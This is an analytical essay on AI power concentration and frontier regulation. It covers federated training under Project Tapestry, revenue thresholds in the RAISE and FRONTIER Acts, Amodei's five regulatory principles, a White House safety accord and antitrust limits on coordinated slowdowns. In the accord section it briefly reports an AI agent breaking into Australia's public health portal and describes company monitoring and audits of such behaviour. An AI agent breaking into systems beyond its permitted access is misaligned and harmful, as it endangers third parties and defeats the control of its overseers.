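Many institutions could share the cost of a model that none of them could afford alone. Project Tapestry aims to do this. The AI Alliance, which has more than 200 member organisations, leads it, and Yann LeCun is the project's chief science adviser. According to Iakovou's *Yann LeCun wants to move artificial intelligence beyond the monoculture of LLMs*, the project would let countries, universities and companies train a shared open model while keeping control of their data.

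The method is federated learning. In its standard form, a coordinator sends every partner a copy of the model. Each partner trains its copy on its own data and returns only the changes to the weights. The coordinator then averages the changes and starts another round:

*w*′ = *w* + (*n*₁/*N*)*Δ*₁ + (*n*₂/*N*)*Δ*₂ + …

Here *w* is the old set of weights, *w*′ is the new set, *Δ*₁ is the first partner's change, and *n*₁/*N* is that partner's share of all the data. A partner with 60% of the data therefore has 60% of the influence, unless the partners agree to divide it differently.

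Communication between partners is slower than communication within one data centre. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a model the size of Apertus takes about 19 minutes to send, and one the size of Kimi K3 takes nearly three and a half hours. Partners would therefore have to train separately for long periods between exchanges, and their copies of the model would diverge. The changes they exchange can also reveal something about their private data, and a hostile partner could send harmful changes.

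Tapestry would spread ownership of the model layer, but every partner would start from the same base model and inherit its flaws. The partners plan to adapt the model to their own languages, cultures and laws, which may remove some of those flaws. In June 2026 Iakovou described the project's aims and method but no finished model, so nobody can yet judge how well Tapestry works.

### What already exists outside the large companies

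Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen looked for working alternatives at every layer of AI. Their October 2026 map for the Decentralization Research Center, *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, draws on 36 interviews and nearly thirty systems, institutions and standards. They found working systems at every layer except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training, which remain concentrated. They conclude that AI development need not end in concentration, and that the alternatives do not depend on matching the frontier.

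Three of the map's case studies come from the people who built the systems, so the map is better evidence that alternatives exist than that they work as well as commercial products. The two exceptions also matter greatly. A school can manage with a year-old model, but a government defending itself against the leading company's AI probably can't, particularly if progress speeds up. The map therefore gives more reason for optimism about everyday independence than about preventing domination.

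In a Cosmos Institute essay that Belshaw excerpts in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Alex Chalmers argues that decentralisation works only within rules that bind everybody, and that somebody has to coordinate the local bodies, set their limits and step in when things go wrong. Chalmers would leave most questions about the use of AI to groups with the relevant knowledge, such as professional bodies, universities and open-source communities. States, alone or together, would handle the few problems above that level, such as securing frontier weights and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

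This division makes sense because having many actors helps with one kind of problem and makes the other harder. Hospitals can adopt different rules for AI and learn from each other's mistakes, but a rule against careless storage of dangerous model weights fails if one developer in twenty breaks it.

Groups such as the AI Now Institute want to move authority to the communities that AI affects. Chalmers criticises them for not explaining when expertise is legitimate or how to prevent capture. The groups could reply that a medical association represents doctors, not nurses or patients.

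He concedes that local institutions, however many there are, cannot undo the concentration of frontier development. He hopes that laboratories would have to satisfy many bodies instead of capturing one regulator. "Freedom has never depended on power being small," he writes; it depends on power having to answer to more than one authority. This gives the professions some leverage as long as laboratories need customers, but a medical association could not refuse a laboratory's best model if the laboratory kept it for itself.

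### What a safety rule costs a small developer

Rules that bind everyone can also drive small developers out. Writing a safety plan, hiring auditors and reporting incidents cost a small company about as much as a large one. A rule that cost each developer $5 million a year would take half the revenue of a company with $10 million in revenue, but only 0.025% for one with $20 billion.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, limits this problem with a revenue threshold. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. With a threshold *T*, no company under the rule pays more than *F*/*T* of its revenue, or 1% in this example.

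Federal proposals use similar thresholds. The first in the table is a discussion draft by US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the draft appears to draw on state laws. Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic published its own framework in June (Quartz, 2026).

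| Proposal | Whom it would cover |
|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, June draft | Companies with at least $500 million in revenue that have trained a frontier model |
| Anthropic's June framework | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if they have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations |
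| FRONTIER Act, duty to hire licensed verifiers | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |

A revenue threshold can miss a company that builds a dangerous model before it earns much. Anthropic's version would cover a developer with no revenue if it spent enough. But the cost of matching a given model falls quickly. If that cost keeps halving every eight months, matching a model that took a $1 billion training run would cost $125 million two years later. More and more exempt companies could then afford to do this, so a test of what the model can do eventually has to replace any fixed threshold in money or computing power.

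Small developers may also suffer from rules that do not apply to them. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the commentator amuse acknowledges that only very large developers would need the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, but worries that there would be too few verifiers. If only three firms qualified and every appointment took nine months, a growing laboratory could run out of money while it waited. The bill's sponsors anticipated this problem and would have Congress's auditors examine the market for verifiers every year.

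### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details of its five principles:

1. Developers would assess risks when they start to train a frontier model, when they start to use it internally and when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
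2. A government agency, or outsiders it approves, would test models and audit developers. The government could block a release, or stop training and internal use, if the risk to society was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. After a large gain in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. The agency could extend the wait.
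5. Models above a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the government could stop the training or use of any that did not.

The first three would take money and staff, which the largest companies can spare most easily. The waiting period would take time, and it might help followers. If a leader three months ahead had to wait 90 days and a follower that was only catching up did not, the follower could close most of the gap. If everyone near the frontier had to wait, the gap would stay about the same. So the effect on diversity would depend on whether Congress applied the wait to every strong model or only to those that advance the frontier. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models.

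David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. But a law aimed at companies near the frontier would mostly not cover such models, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to reduce the burden on smaller companies behind the frontier. Sacks's objection is stronger for a well-funded newcomer about to reach the frontier, because it would take on all five duties just as it began to threaten the leaders. Safety advocates have also long stressed that anyone can download a model and strip out its safeguards, and exempting small custom models would leave that risk in place.

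Some people question AI companies' motives for supporting safety legislation or a slowdown. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, von Thun says that many of the views about safety are genuine, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its CEO, asked for it to slow down. Others think he asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

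A rule could also burden newcomers without making anyone safer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the plan but doubts that a law could specify a risk report that is hard to game. He adds that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If companies can game the reports, a small company would bear the expense of a rule that a large one could afford to satisfy only on paper.

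Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan moved in the same direction on 19 November with a plan to let stricter state laws survive the FRONTIER Act. Letting states set stricter rules is a form of pluralism among governments and fits Chalmers's idea of several authorities. It also means a developer may have to follow many sets of rules, which again costs small companies most.

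The power to block a model would concentrate control in the agency that held it. After the order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users, it is easy to imagine a government delaying the model of a company it disliked. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency restrictions but provide for administrative review and limited court review. For a small developer, the speed of that review matters as much as its fairness.

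### The White House accord

The companies have so far accepted only voluntary rules. The White House accord of September has four layers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

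Trump called the accord morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports.

The accord binds only its signatories, so it places no direct burden on small developers. The risk to them comes from the standards that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body, to launch by early 2027. If insurers or large customers began to require its approval, these three companies would set the conditions under which their competitors could sell. They would also write the rules for reporting their own failures. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents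 had broken into Australia's public health portal, Görgen writes, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

If competitors agree to delay their next products, customers must use the old ones for longer. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and existing protections for joint research cover it only partly. The law that keeps AI companies independent of one another therefore also makes it harder for them to agree on a common pace, which greatly reduced the risk in Gan's model.

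In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He accepted that some of this would need government support. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he wrote that the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman and Musk publicly backed the general idea of slowing down.

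On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will have to show an agreement, and people can endorse the same idea without making one. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Still, companies face possible suits from customers as well as regulators, and customers who win can recover three times their losses.

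Few officials favoured an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one because OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks. Yet Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and want a different structure for safety talks.

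Whether cooperation between the companies breaks antitrust law depends largely on what they discuss. In 2014 the US authorities said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Two laboratories can therefore probably warn each other about a new way to defeat their safeguards. A slowdown would require them to agree on how fast to develop models, how capable to make them or when to release them, and the 2014 statement does not settle whether they may do so.

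In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing antitrust law already allows this kind of cooperation or whether regulators should give clearer guidance. Guidance would be useful because the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central. Unlike a broad exemption, guidance would not let the leading companies coordinate on other things. But it only describes how regulators intend to act. Subscribers could still sue, and a company that feared such a suit might still refuse to join a slowdown.

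A law imposing the same waiting period on every frontier developer would avoid the problem, since the companies would not need an agreement among themselves. It would also bind a company that would have refused to join a pact. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had not passed such a law, and an American law could not bind a laboratory in Beijing.
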